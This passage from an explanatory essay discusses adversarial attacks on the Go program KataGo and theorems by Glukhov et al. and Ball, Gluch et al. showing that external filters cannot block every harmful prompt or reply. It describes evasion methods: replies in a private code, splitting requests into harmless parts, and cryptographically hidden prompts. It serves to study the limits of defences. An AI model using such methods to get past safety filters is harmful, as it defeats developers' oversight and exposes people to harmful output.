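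The defences did make attacks harder. More search almost eliminated one adversary's wins against the program from the nine rounds, although another still won 42% of its games at a much higher search setting. The gift adversary needed only 6% of the computation used to train its opponent, and the separately trained ring adversary needed less than 5%.

The exact rules made the results easy to score without a judge, which is a clear advantage over jailbreak research and fits the measurement reading. But a definition of winning doesn't identify which positions are dangerous. KataGo estimates this with a neural network, which has no equivalent of the programmer's check that n is at most 100. Nobody can read through the network's weights and conclude that it will never misjudge a ring.

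Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or using training methods that explore more strategies. They also suggest changing the threat model. In their tests, each adversary could practise against a frozen copy of its opponent, and a program that kept updating itself would be harder to study. Goodfellow proposed image classifiers that keep changing for much the same reason.

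### Theorems about filtering any prompt

A chatbot's developer could leave the model unrestricted and add a filter that blocks harmful prompts and replies. Theorists have proved that no such filter can work for every possible model and prompt.

Glukhov and colleagues' *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes filtering text by its form from filtering it by its meaning. It argues that filtering outputs by meaning is impossible in general because language models can follow instructions. For example, a user could ask for a reply in a private code and decode it later, while the filter receives only apparent nonsense. The paper also shows that the filtering problem can be undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Even a filter that judged each output correctly could miss harmful requests that a user had split into harmless parts.

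Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but it still allows many useful ones. No program can determine for every other program whether it is memory-safe, yet Claude proved this property for 239 test programs, though it couldn't find a proof for others. A filter could reject anything it can't classify, just as some learning algorithms abstain, but it would then refuse some harmless requests. *LLM Censorship* recommends adapting methods from computer security, and CaMeL is a later example.

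Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove several results about filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts, run much faster than the model, and must accept harmless prompts with high probability. They prove that for some models, an attacker can easily write prompts that cause harmful outputs but that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

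The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers proposed one in 1996, but like most of cryptography, its security rests on an unproven assumption. Other versions of the theorem allow more powerful filters or cover the model's replies:

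| What the filter reads | Which filters fail | Further condition | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | All efficient filters | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | All efficient filters | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model | Public-key encryption |
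| Prompts and replies | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model | Neither the filter nor the model can check directly whether a reply is harmful | Time-lock puzzles |

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Ball and colleagues also prove a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

These theorems prove that some models can't be made safe with an external filter, but not that any model in use today is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often a particular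 filter will fail.

The theorems about prompts also assume a large variety of harmless prompts. They don't apply, for example, to a service that accepts only 20 fixed questions, because its filter can reject everything else. Limiting inputs this way avoids the problem but would make a general-purpose chatbot useless.

The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the filter safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. A filter could also use the model's internal workings, as the linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does. The theorems allow such a defence but don't guarantee that it will work. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Their proofs support this only for a developer who wants a guarantee that covers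 every possible model.

The theorem about replies depends on harm being hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that building a filter would be trivial if harmful outputs were easy to identify. CaMeL's interpreter can check whether an email's recipient is on the list of people allowed to read the budget, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from enforcing that rule. The theorem is much more relevant to an example from Ball and colleagues, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients.
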